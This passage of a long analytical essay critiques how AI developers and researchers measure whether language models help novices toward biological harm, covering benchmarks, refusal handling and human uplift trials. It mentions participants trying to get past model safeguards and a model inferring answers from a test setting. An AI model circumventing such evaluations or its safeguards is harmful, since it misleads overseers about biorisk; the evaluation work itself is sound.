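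SecureBio accepts this objection in part. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can teach a beginner enough to ask a good question. That may be true, but the test doesn't measure it. Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that VCT covers only single exchanges, in which the model gets one question and gives one answer. Real help would take many exchanges over weeks, with a user who forgets to mention things and misunderstands some of the replies. An early error, which would lose one mark on a benchmark, could also affect everything that follows.

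Models can also score well by recalling answers that they could not work out. This can happen when a test's questions, or the papers behind them, are on the internet and end up in a model's training data. Tests based on published procedures, such as ProtocolQA, are the most likely to have this problem. OpenAI's use of unpublished procedures is a sensible precaution.

Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent every kind of leak. OpenAI retired one of its other biology tests partly because the name of a setting in the test's software had let early versions of a model infer how many of the answer options were correct.

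The tests' lack of a human user is a larger problem than any of these, because a model gets full credit for a correct answer that a novice might misread or be unable to act on. The UK AI Security Institute says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate gives. Testers would have to give novices the same questions with and without a model to learn how much it improves their scores.

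### Scores that are too low

When testers count refusals as failures, a model's score drops and reflects both its knowledge and how often it refuses. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on worrying pathogens, but it scored higher on the few it answered than GPT-5.5 did on the whole test.

Testers often leave out the refused questions, but the remaining ones may not be representative. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets 7 of the other 10 right, it scores 7% when refusals count as failures and 70% when they are left out. The 7% describes what an ordinary user would get. Neither number describes what an attacker would get after defeating the refusals, because the model may have answered only the most innocent questions, which could be easier or harder than the rest. Testing a version without refusal training avoids this problem. Anthropic did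 this where it could with Claude Opus 4, but outsiders usually can't.

A model may also do badly because nobody tried hard enough to get a good answer out of it. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance by giving it more time to reason, better instructions or a search engine. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. Ho and Berg found that developers often don't report what kinds of elicitation the testers used or whether it was enough. General models can also do more now when they have tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that general models could begin to operate specialised biological software.

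Companies also run different variations of VCT, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found when it compared recent reports with the STREAM reporting standard. Ho and Berg point out that models score lower when they must select every correct statement than when they answer ordinary multiple-choice questions or write their own answers. A company that uses an easier version will therefore report a higher score for an equally capable model. The reports don't always give enough detail for readers to tell which version was used. For any one test, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 criteria, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

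### When a test stops being useful

People in the field call a benchmark saturated when the best models are so close to the maximum score that their results can't be used to rank them. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 used the word differently, calling VCT saturated because models had outscored the human experts. Ho and Berg think it was a mistake to call VCT saturated, since the best score at the time was 43.8%.

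Astra was wrong on more than 40% of the VCT questions it answered, so the test still isn't saturated in the usual sense. But the comparison with human experts has reached its limit, because a model that beats every virologist in the sample can't score any higher on that measure. OpenAI has a similar problem with TroubleshootingBench, which it is considering retiring.

When models already answer most of a test's questions correctly, the average score can hide further progress. If every new model easily answers 90 out of 100 questions, a model that also solves half of the remaining ten scores only five points higher, though those may be the questions that matter. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for such progress using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each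 question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many biology questions are no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risks.

That finding is a reason not to be reassured by flat scores on old benchmarks. It doesn't show that the risk has grown by any particular amount, because the link between the difficult tasks and real attacks is a theory. SecureBio has as much reason as anyone to believe in these tests, but its *2025 in Review* says that how scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

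### What a low score can establish

Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds very little risk, while a good result is "highly ambiguous", because knowledge is necessary for this kind of help but not sufficient. A model that can't work out why an experiment failed can't explain it to a novice, however skilled or determined. But even a correct explanation, which might help some novices a great deal, is of no use to someone who can't follow it.

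A low score is reassuring, though, only if the testers dealt with refusals and made a serious attempt to draw out what the model can do. Otherwise, the score may just reflect refusals or bad prompting. The test must also cover the right subject. VCT is about viruses, so a low score on it wouldn't show that a model is unable to help with a toxin.

In 2022 and 2023 developers could have used low scores in this way, since models were still mostly worse than experts. Benchmarks were the cheapest test that could clear a model, and they can no longer clear developers' best models, which is one reason Anthropic and OpenAI have found it so hard to rule out uplift. They can still clear weaker models, including small ones that people run on their own computers, and they can show whether removing hazardous material from a model's training text has kept knowledge of the subject out of the model.

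## Trials of written plans with and without a model

Benchmarks leave out the human user, so researchers also run trials in which people answer biology questions or write a plan, with or without a model, and experts mark the results. Nobody carries out the plans, so these trials can cover work too dangerous to attempt. The early trials found no significant benefit from a model, but most since 2025 have found a large one. Models improved a great deal in between, but researchers also changed the tasks, the safeguards and the groups they compared, so better models may not explain the whole difference.

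### The first trials

In January 2024 RAND published a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that figure is below 5%.

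The teams used two models from the summer of 2023. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the control teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Both models had their ordinary safeguards, and their refusals hindered the teams. RAND therefore tested what an attacker could get from the public chatbots of the time, which may have been less than the models could have provided without safeguards.

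The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger trial, with individuals instead of teams. Fifty participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. Participants had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to the release of an agent. Each task involved a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan.

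Specialists from Gryphon Scientific graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. Average accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness scores were also higher, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant. People with GPT-4 didn't work faster, find the tasks easier or give more original answers.

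The experts appear to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent much of their time trying to get past its safeguards. The trial therefore can't show how much of the experts' larger gain came from their expertise.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar exercise that Meta ran for its Llama 3 models. Teams planned a chemical or biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3, which could search the web, read documents and run code. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each stage of the plans, and Meta combined their marks into one score. It found no significant uplift from Llama 3, either overall or when it analysed each model size and each type of attack separately.

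### What a small trial can miss

"No significant difference" means only that chance could easily have produced a gap as large as the one the researchers saw. People often misread it as "no difference". Chance can produce large gaps in a small trial, so such a trial may show no significant difference even if the model helps.

If a model doubled the share of people who write a workable plan, from 20% to 40%, a trial with 25 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference less than half the time. RAND had even fewer results to compare, because each team wrote one plan and there were only 15 plans across all the conditions. Meta's separate results for each model and each kind of attack add little reassurance, since each subgroup has fewer teams than the whole trial.

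A null result from a large trial is more informative than one from a small trial, because it can rule out all but small effects. Researchers can show which effects they have ruled out by giving a confidence interval, which is a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. An interval from a 10% loss to a 10% gain would be good evidence that a model adds little. A result with an interval from a 50% loss to a 200% gain would also count as "not significant", but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the model helps.

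OpenAI summarised the result of its trial as "at most a mild uplift", though it acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. The average gains were mild, but the trial was too small to establish the upper limit that "at most" implies.

### OpenAI's choice of threshold

OpenAI's result also depended on how many comparisons it made. It compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, for a total of 50 comparisons. At a 5% threshold, two or three of these would appear "significant" by luck even if the model made no difference. To guard against this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If it counted all 50, the threshold for each comparison was 0.1%.

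Such a strict threshold makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group and a 5% threshold, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). With a 0.1% threshold, the difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the trial to have the same chance.

In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, because it would not have needed to correct for multiple comparisons. A reader could therefore use the same data to report either that GPT-4 significantly improved accuracy or that it had no significant effect.

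Both versions are honest, but choosing a measure after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. OpenAI could have avoided this by naming total accuracy as its main measure in advance and treating the rest as secondary. It objects that the usual method guards mainly against false alarms, whereas in safety testing a missed danger may do far more harm. The trial is best read as weak evidence of uplift, especially for experts who had a model that did not refuse requests.

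### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

Two years later, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gains. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies data for training them, ran the trial together. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complicated biological experiments. The trial used eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, all done on paper or a computer.

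In one part of the trial, ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with models and with the internet alone, so Zhang and colleagues could compare each person's results under both conditions. In the other part, 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and design tasks. Most did one task each, and Zhang and colleagues randomly decided whether they could use models.

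Participants with access to models could use several at once, mainly models from early to mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could compare the models' answers and use Google's Deep Research tool to write reports. The control group had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. Zhang and colleagues can't rule out cheating outside their platform, but most of the people answering written questions worked in the office for an hourly wage without bonuses, so they had little reason to cheat.

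Participants also had much more time than in OpenAI's trial, where each task took about 20 to 30 minutes. They could spend an hour and a half on a typical multiple-choice question, five or six hours on some other tasks and 13 hours on the longest. Every half hour they recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. The scores of people with models improved over time on most tests, while the control group's scores hardly changed.

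Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The gains varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| SecureBio's test on worrying human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A coding task in DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
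| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The 4.16 is easy to misread because the interval Zhang and colleagues give with it is for an odds ratio, which compares odds (successes divided by failures) instead of success rates. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. This is a large gain, and even the low end of the interval would be substantial. But people with models still got more than four out of five answers wrong, partly because many of the questions used VCT's strict format.

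The interval's precision also depends on who took part. Ten people answered all the written questions between them, and typically only two of them worked on each question. Hundreds of answers can show that models helped those ten people, but they are weaker evidence of how much other novices would gain. Some participants in the trial as a whole had experience testing models or writing prompts, which most novices lack.

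### Beating the experts and losing to the models

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' results. On VCT, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts did better on the fourth, a test of basic molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, though, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these multiple-choice tests. With the same time, some experts might have scored as well as the novices. Comparing novices with and without models is fairer, because both groups worked under the same limits.

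On most of the tests, the best models did better alone than novices did with help from models. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. The novices were therefore discarding or overlooking correct answers. According to an automated analysis of their comments, 83% of the assisted novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to believe when models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

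This suggests that novices could do even better on such tests by trusting the models more. But on tasks where the models make serious mistakes, a novice who always defers to them will copy those mistakes.

The models' strong performance without novices also raises doubt about what the trial measured. Experts had written the questions, as they had for the benchmarks, so a novice could paste one into a model and copy the answer. The trial is better evidence that novices can get correct answers from models than that they can work out what to ask.

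Novices with models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest the novices did better because conversation between a person and a model is especially useful for less structured tasks. The result is weak support for this explanation, because a few participants found questions from the test online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

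### The task most like a plan

The long virology design task came closest to planning a real project. Fifteen people had up to 13 hours to study a scientific paper and work through six connected parts of a laboratory procedure. Those with models scored an average of 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues think this result arose because they gave every participant the publication containing the main method, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, models help novices more with finding the right document than with applying it. That would fit the sceptics' view that models mostly replace a search. But the trial had only 15 participants, so it could have missed a considerable benefit. The researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions they gave the participants.

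*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the trial as testing knowledge retrieval, reasoning and protocol design, and says models already perform near or above expert level in these areas. The evidence from the trial is much stronger for knowledge retrieval and reasoning than for protocol design. The commentary also repeats the claim that nearly 90% of participants reported no difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

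An automated analysis of participants' comments found no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards in 89.6% of cases, but people may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The same analysis recorded model refusals for 22% of the control group, who weren't using a model, so its labels may not be reliable. Many of the questions were also about ordinary biology, which a well-designed safeguard should let through. When the researchers gave the long virology task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts.

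### The British study of written procedures

The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, with either a leading model or the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues saw no gain on this kind of task, but in this trial the odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

This is good evidence that a model can help people write a procedure, and not only answer test questions. The two results may differ because Zhang and colleagues supplied the key paper, or because their trial was too small. They also compared average scores, whereas the institute compared how many people reached a standard it considered feasible.

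Like the 4.16, the 4.7 is an odds ratio. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models made a feasible procedure "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if hardly anyone in the control group succeeded. If 5% of the control group succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 20% succeeded with a model, or four times the control rate. If half of the control group succeeded, it would mean about 82% with a model, which is less than twice the control rate. The 4.7 shows that models helped, but working out how many more people succeeded would require the success rates of both groups.

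The institute carried out selected procedures written by models to check that its marking scheme gave sensible scores, which makes the scheme more credible. Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested the capability in a real laboratory, but these checks don't show that the non-experts performed the procedures they wrote.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic's two-day planning trials for its Claude 4 models resembled attack planning more closely than any of these question sets did. Participants given Claude used a version without safeguards, and the uplift with Claude Opus 4 was 2.53-fold.

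Anthropic contrasts these results with RAND's, which it says came from a similar design. It attributes the difference mainly to better models, which probably explain much of it. But RAND's teams also faced refusals, which Anthropic's participants did not. To separate the two causes, someone would have to repeat the trial with an old model and a new one, both without safeguards.

The 2.53 is also a ratio of average scores on the rubric. It does not mean that people with Claude were 2.53 times as likely to obtain a weapon, since no one tried. The control group's scores limit how high such a ratio can go. If the group with only the internet averages 25%, even a perfect score with the model would be only four times as high, which is below the five times that Anthropic had set as the level of significant additional risk. A company that sets its limit as a ratio should therefore check that the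 control group's scores are low enough for the trial to reach it.

In Anthropic's later trial of Claude Opus 4.5, in 2025, biologists with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with the internet alone. This ratio is not comparable with the one for Opus 4, because the participants had much more training and the task was different.

In 2026 the company ran a trial for Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, again biologists with doctorates. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with a model scored about 0.64 and the control group about 0.37, and the difference was statistically significant. The ratio was about 1.7, and it could not have exceeded 2.7 because the scale ends at 1. A gain of 27 percentage points is considerable among trained biologists, and the result addresses the objection that the apparent gains in earlier trials might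 be due to chance. But the experts who judged the plans considered none of them fully viable.

The plant-disease exercise for Claude Mythos 5 tested whether a model can make up for a missing specialist. It doesn't show how much of the teams' success came from the model, because Anthropic doesn't mention a comparison group of general biologists working without it.

### Why a better plan may still fail

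A plan can score highly and still fail. If a project has 20 essential steps, each worth one mark, a plan with 19 correct steps scores 95%, but the one wrong step may stop the project. In an earlier trial by Anthropic, even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Because an attacker needs a complete plan, grading methods that account for serious errors and omissions are more informative than a simple average. Anthropic counts critical failures, meaning errors that would stop the work, separately from the overall score. OpenAI's marking scheme gave no credit for advanced steps in a section if the participant had missed a basic one. The UK AI Security Institute treats any procedure that lacks an essential part as infeasible, however good the rest is.

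Average scores can mislead in either direction. Suppose a plan depends on ten independent decisions, and people get each one right half the time with the internet and three-quarters of the time with a model. Their average scores would be 50% and 75%, an uplift of 1.5 times. But the chance of getting all ten right would rise more than fiftyfold, from about 0.1% to 5.6%. A modest gain in the average score can therefore mean a large relative gain in plans with no errors, though most plans would still fail.

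The opposite happens if the model always gets one essential decision wrong. The average score would still rise because the other nine answers improve, but the chance of a complete plan would fall to zero unless the user noticed the mistake. Knowing which mistakes remain and whether novices can detect them is therefore more useful than the average score.

There is some evidence that novices would miss these mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. The figure for the control group was about 35%, so the models improved people's judgement of their own answers but left them far too confident. In a 2025 study by Esvelt, biologists with graduate training predicted the consequences of a biological hazard they didn't know well. Those with models did slightly worse than those without, though not significantly,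 and false information from the models misled some of them.

A count of the critical errors in a written plan could overstate or understate the chance that a real project would fail. An attacker could discover an error during the work and ask the model how to fix it. A real project could also fail because of poor technique or bad materials, problems that don't show up in a written plan.

Marking written work can also favour people with models because models write a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the answers of people with models averaged 92 words, compared with 41 for the control group. OpenAI also saw longer answers from people with models, and warned that its completeness scores might reflect how much people wrote down instead of how much they had found out. A person searching the web may find a detail and not record it, while a model includes it automatically. Graders may also recognise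 a model's style without being told who used one, which would weaken the blinding.

Rubric writers may also deliberately leave out some of the most important points, because a full list of what makes a plan work would itself be dangerous. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a plan was complete.

### Comparing one model with another

*BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes a small trial by Reflection, a company that releases its models for anyone to download. Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, would help novices more than Kimi K3, another openly released model. It recruited 20 people with no more than an undergraduate education and no background in science or engineering, and assigned ten to each model under a false name. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus from a past pandemic, using only their assigned model for help.

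An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted requirements, which made up 80% of the final score. The rest depended on how far the plan got through the sequence of steps before failing. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about which model is more helpful.

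Refusals may also have affected the scores. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. The two models scored almost the same on SecureBio's test of worrying pathogens, 61% for Beam and 60% for Kimi K3. If refusals held back the people using Beam, the result is less reassuring for a model that anyone can download, because users can retrain it to refuse less.

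Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The many zeros are some evidence for this, because a model can't have helped much if almost everyone who used it failed completely. However, one person scored 56, and nobody knows how that person would have done with only a search engine. Ten people are also too few to rule out occasional success, since the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26% even if none of them had written a workable plan.

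The trial had no internet-only group because Reflection was asking about Beam's marginal risk, which is a reasonable question for a company deciding whether to release a model. If Kimi K3 is already available and equally helpful, withholding Beam would protect few people. But the comparison can't show whether language models as a whole have made attacks easier, because both groups had one.

Comparing each new model only with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase. If five successive models each make novices 10% more successful than the one before, every company can truthfully say its model adds little, even though the five together raise the success rate by about 61%. A trial could measure both the total uplift and the new model's share of it by comparing three groups: one with the internet alone, one with an existing model and one with the new model.

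## Trials in the laboratory with and without a model

A beginner can have a good plan and still fail to carry it out. To learn whether a model's written help leads to success in the laboratory, researchers have to compare how many novices complete the work there with and without a model. Very few such trials have been made public. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief.

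### The Los Alamos pilot

The task in the Los Alamos pilot was to get harmless bacteria to make a protein, which is routine work for a biologist. The work took three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave five of the ten volunteers both the internet and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

One person in the control group and three with the model finished on the first attempt. If the model made no difference, the model group would be at least this far ahead by chance about a quarter of the time. With one success in the control group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five people with the model had finished.

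Almost everyone got through the first day, and everyone who reached the third day got through it. Three of the four people left in the control group failed to get through the second day, as did two of the five left in the group with the model. The apparent benefit therefore comes almost entirely from one day's work by nine people.

People who failed could try again with some guidance from an expert. After that, three people in the control group, who had only the internet, and four in the model group had finished. The researchers then tested the samples and found the protein in two from the control group and three from the model group, so the gap between the groups had narrowed to one person.

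Romero-Severson and colleagues say the results are consistent with uplift, but they are also consistent with no uplift. The pilot was more useful for showing how people and models work together. In rehearsals, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

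The team concluded that studies like this shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary too much. It recommended recording each mistake in detail and using the records to build benchmarks that developers can run on every new model. This is a good way to learn how a model helps or misleads people, but finding out whether models raise the success rate still requires comparing enough people with and without one.

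### How Active Site ran its trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and received an hourly wage, plus a bonus for completing the study.

These novices were unrepresentative of the public. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end averaged about 115, compared with 100 in the general population.

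An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The control group could watch videos and read papers and online forums, but could not post questions. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Four people in the control group later admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

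People in the model group could switch freely between the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers. All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before they were randomly assigned to a group.

The five tasks began with a warm-up in handling small amounts of liquid and ended with measuring an amount of genetic material. The three core tasks in between were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. These three represent the main laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody's work could produce a dangerous agent.

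Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from, because two coordinators had collected and shuffled the samples first.

### What the novices achieved

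The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
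| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The P values come from one-sided tests, which check only whether the model group did better. A two-sided test, which also checks whether it did worse, would have given a P value of around 0.1 for growing cells instead of 0.059.

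The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where participants with models succeeded 13.6 percentage points more often than those without, counting all participants. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had also planned this supporting analysis, but it deserves less weight than the result for all participants. They tested several tasks in two sets of participants without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one result below 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

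People with models also took about six days less on the cell task on average, counting anyone who never completed it as having taken the whole trial. Part of this difference therefore reflects the larger number of successes in the model group rather than quicker work, although *From Protocol to Pipette* describes it as people with models succeeding six days faster. Hong and colleagues planned the comparison in advance but labelled it exploratory.

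Two details make the results of the separate tasks harder to interpret. People had to keep cells alive before they could try to produce a virus, so a model that helped with cells would also let more people attempt virus production. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in virus production because they had supplied too little material for people to reach the original one. They did this before they knew who was in each group, so they could not have chosen a threshold that favoured either group.

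### The pooled estimate and partial progress

So few people finished most tasks that Hong and colleagues decided, after seeing the results, to combine the data from all five. They used a Bayesian model, a statistical method that starts with a loose assumption about which effects are plausible and updates it with the data. They assumed that language models would have similar but not identical effects on the five tasks, so they could use the results for one task to improve the estimates for the others.

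The method estimated that on a typical task of this kind, people with models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them. If the method's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The estimated probability that models help at all was 85.5%.

For the three core tasks together, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although people with models finished all three slightly less often than people without. The estimate is higher than the raw result because it also draws on the separate tasks, most of which went better with a model. Using those tasks is reasonable if they are alike, but less so if models explain some kinds of laboratory work well and others badly.

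Hong and colleagues say the estimate probably rules out an effect larger than about 2.6-fold. That limit applies to one typical task, and a modest effect on each task could become a large effect over a long project. For example, if a model made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, it would make them almost three times as likely to succeed at all three.

Success and failure are also crude measures when most people fail. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had registered a milestone partway through each task. People with models reached it more often than people without them in three of the four main tasks, and equally often in the fourth, virus production. An exploratory analysis divided those tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead at all but the final step of assembling DNA.

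In its own summary, Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 steps. Either figure sounds more conclusive than it is, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a small early lead can also raise the counts for later steps. The estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is fairly good evidence that models help people get started, but that is of little use to an attacker who doesn't finish.

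### What nine successes can show

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers have to estimate it before the trial, and the estimate depends on how many participants they expect to succeed.

After pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the experts and forecasters they surveyed had also expected a benefit.

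When planning the trial, the team expected 53% of the control group to succeed at growing cells, and 55% did. Its estimates for the other two core tasks were far too high. It expected 58.5% of the control group to assemble the DNA and 42% to produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did.

With such low success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise from the control group's 6.6% to about 12.4%. So the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would raise the rate to about 17.5%.

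Five people in the control group finished, so at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish for the result to be statistically significant. If two more people with models had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Active Site says that one or two lucky people could change the main result.

The trial was more informative about the difference in percentage points. The model group's rate was 1.4 points lower, with a confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. A gain of 21.6 points, which the team had planned for, is therefore very unlikely. Mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of these novices to do the core work in eight weeks, but they may have helped a few more in every hundred to do it.

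This trial is good evidence against the large effect that many experts expected, but it couldn't distinguish no effect from a doubling, so it is poor evidence that models add nothing. Whether a doubling from a low rate would matter depends on how many people try, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

### Wrong advice on a design step

People with models did slightly worse at assembling DNA than people without. The planners had expected models to help most with this task, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%. Part of the task is done on a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable way to join them before starting the physical work. A model should be able to help with this part, since it takes no manual skill.

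According to the original analysis, the design step went well. Sixty people with models got far enough to request materials, and the trial's records counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people finished the task. It looked as if 44 people had known what to do but been unable to do it, as we would expect if hands-on skill were the main barrier.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that requests had been recorded as correct if they included the right pieces, even if the person had also asked for several wrong ones. Many of these people then used the wrong pieces in the laboratory.

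Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person according to what they had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a wrong combination and four had the right pieces but an unsuitable method. The other 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Those 12 would have been 21% of the original 56.

More than half of the people who requested materials had a design that could not work, however skilled they were with their hands. The transcripts show that the models had often given wrong advice. The trial therefore doesn't simply show that models supply the knowledge and novices fail for lack of manual skill.

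The 41% is harder to interpret, because the 29 people were not a random sample of the 60. People who got the design right may have been more careful, better at reasoning or better at questioning a model, and all of these could also help with the lab work. Hong and colleagues found that participants with higher scores on the reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells, which gives this idea some support. If the other 31 had received correct advice, they might have succeeded less often than the 29 did.

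Using the last attempt could also push the figure up. People who succeeded usually had no reason to try again, so their last attempt was the one that worked. But a person with a workable design who made a mistake at the bench might have blamed the design and switched to a worse one. The recoding would then count that person as a design failure, although the mistake at the bench had stopped them first. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench could be "as high as 41%".

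Hypothetical outcomes for the other 31 people show how much this matters. If correct advice had let 41% of them succeed, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have finished, or 32%. If it had let a fifth succeed, about 18 would have finished, or 24%. If it had let none succeed, the total would have stayed at 12, or 16%. The control group's rate was 18%, so with correct advice the models could have produced anything from a considerable gain to none.

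Even on the most generous reading, laboratory work remained a substantial barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable design still failed, though some may have run out of time. The 41% success rate among these 29 does not measure uplift, because all of them had models. The control group faced the same design choices, and 14 of its members completed the task without using a model.

It is also unclear how much of the wrong advice was due to the models and how much to the prompts. A model can give the right advice only if the person gives it enough information, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed badly with poor prompts. A specialist might have got a correct answer from the same model with a better prompt. This matters little for a trial about novices, since it tests the results they get with their own prompts, but it matters for predicting what a newer model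 would do.

### Why high test scores did not carry over

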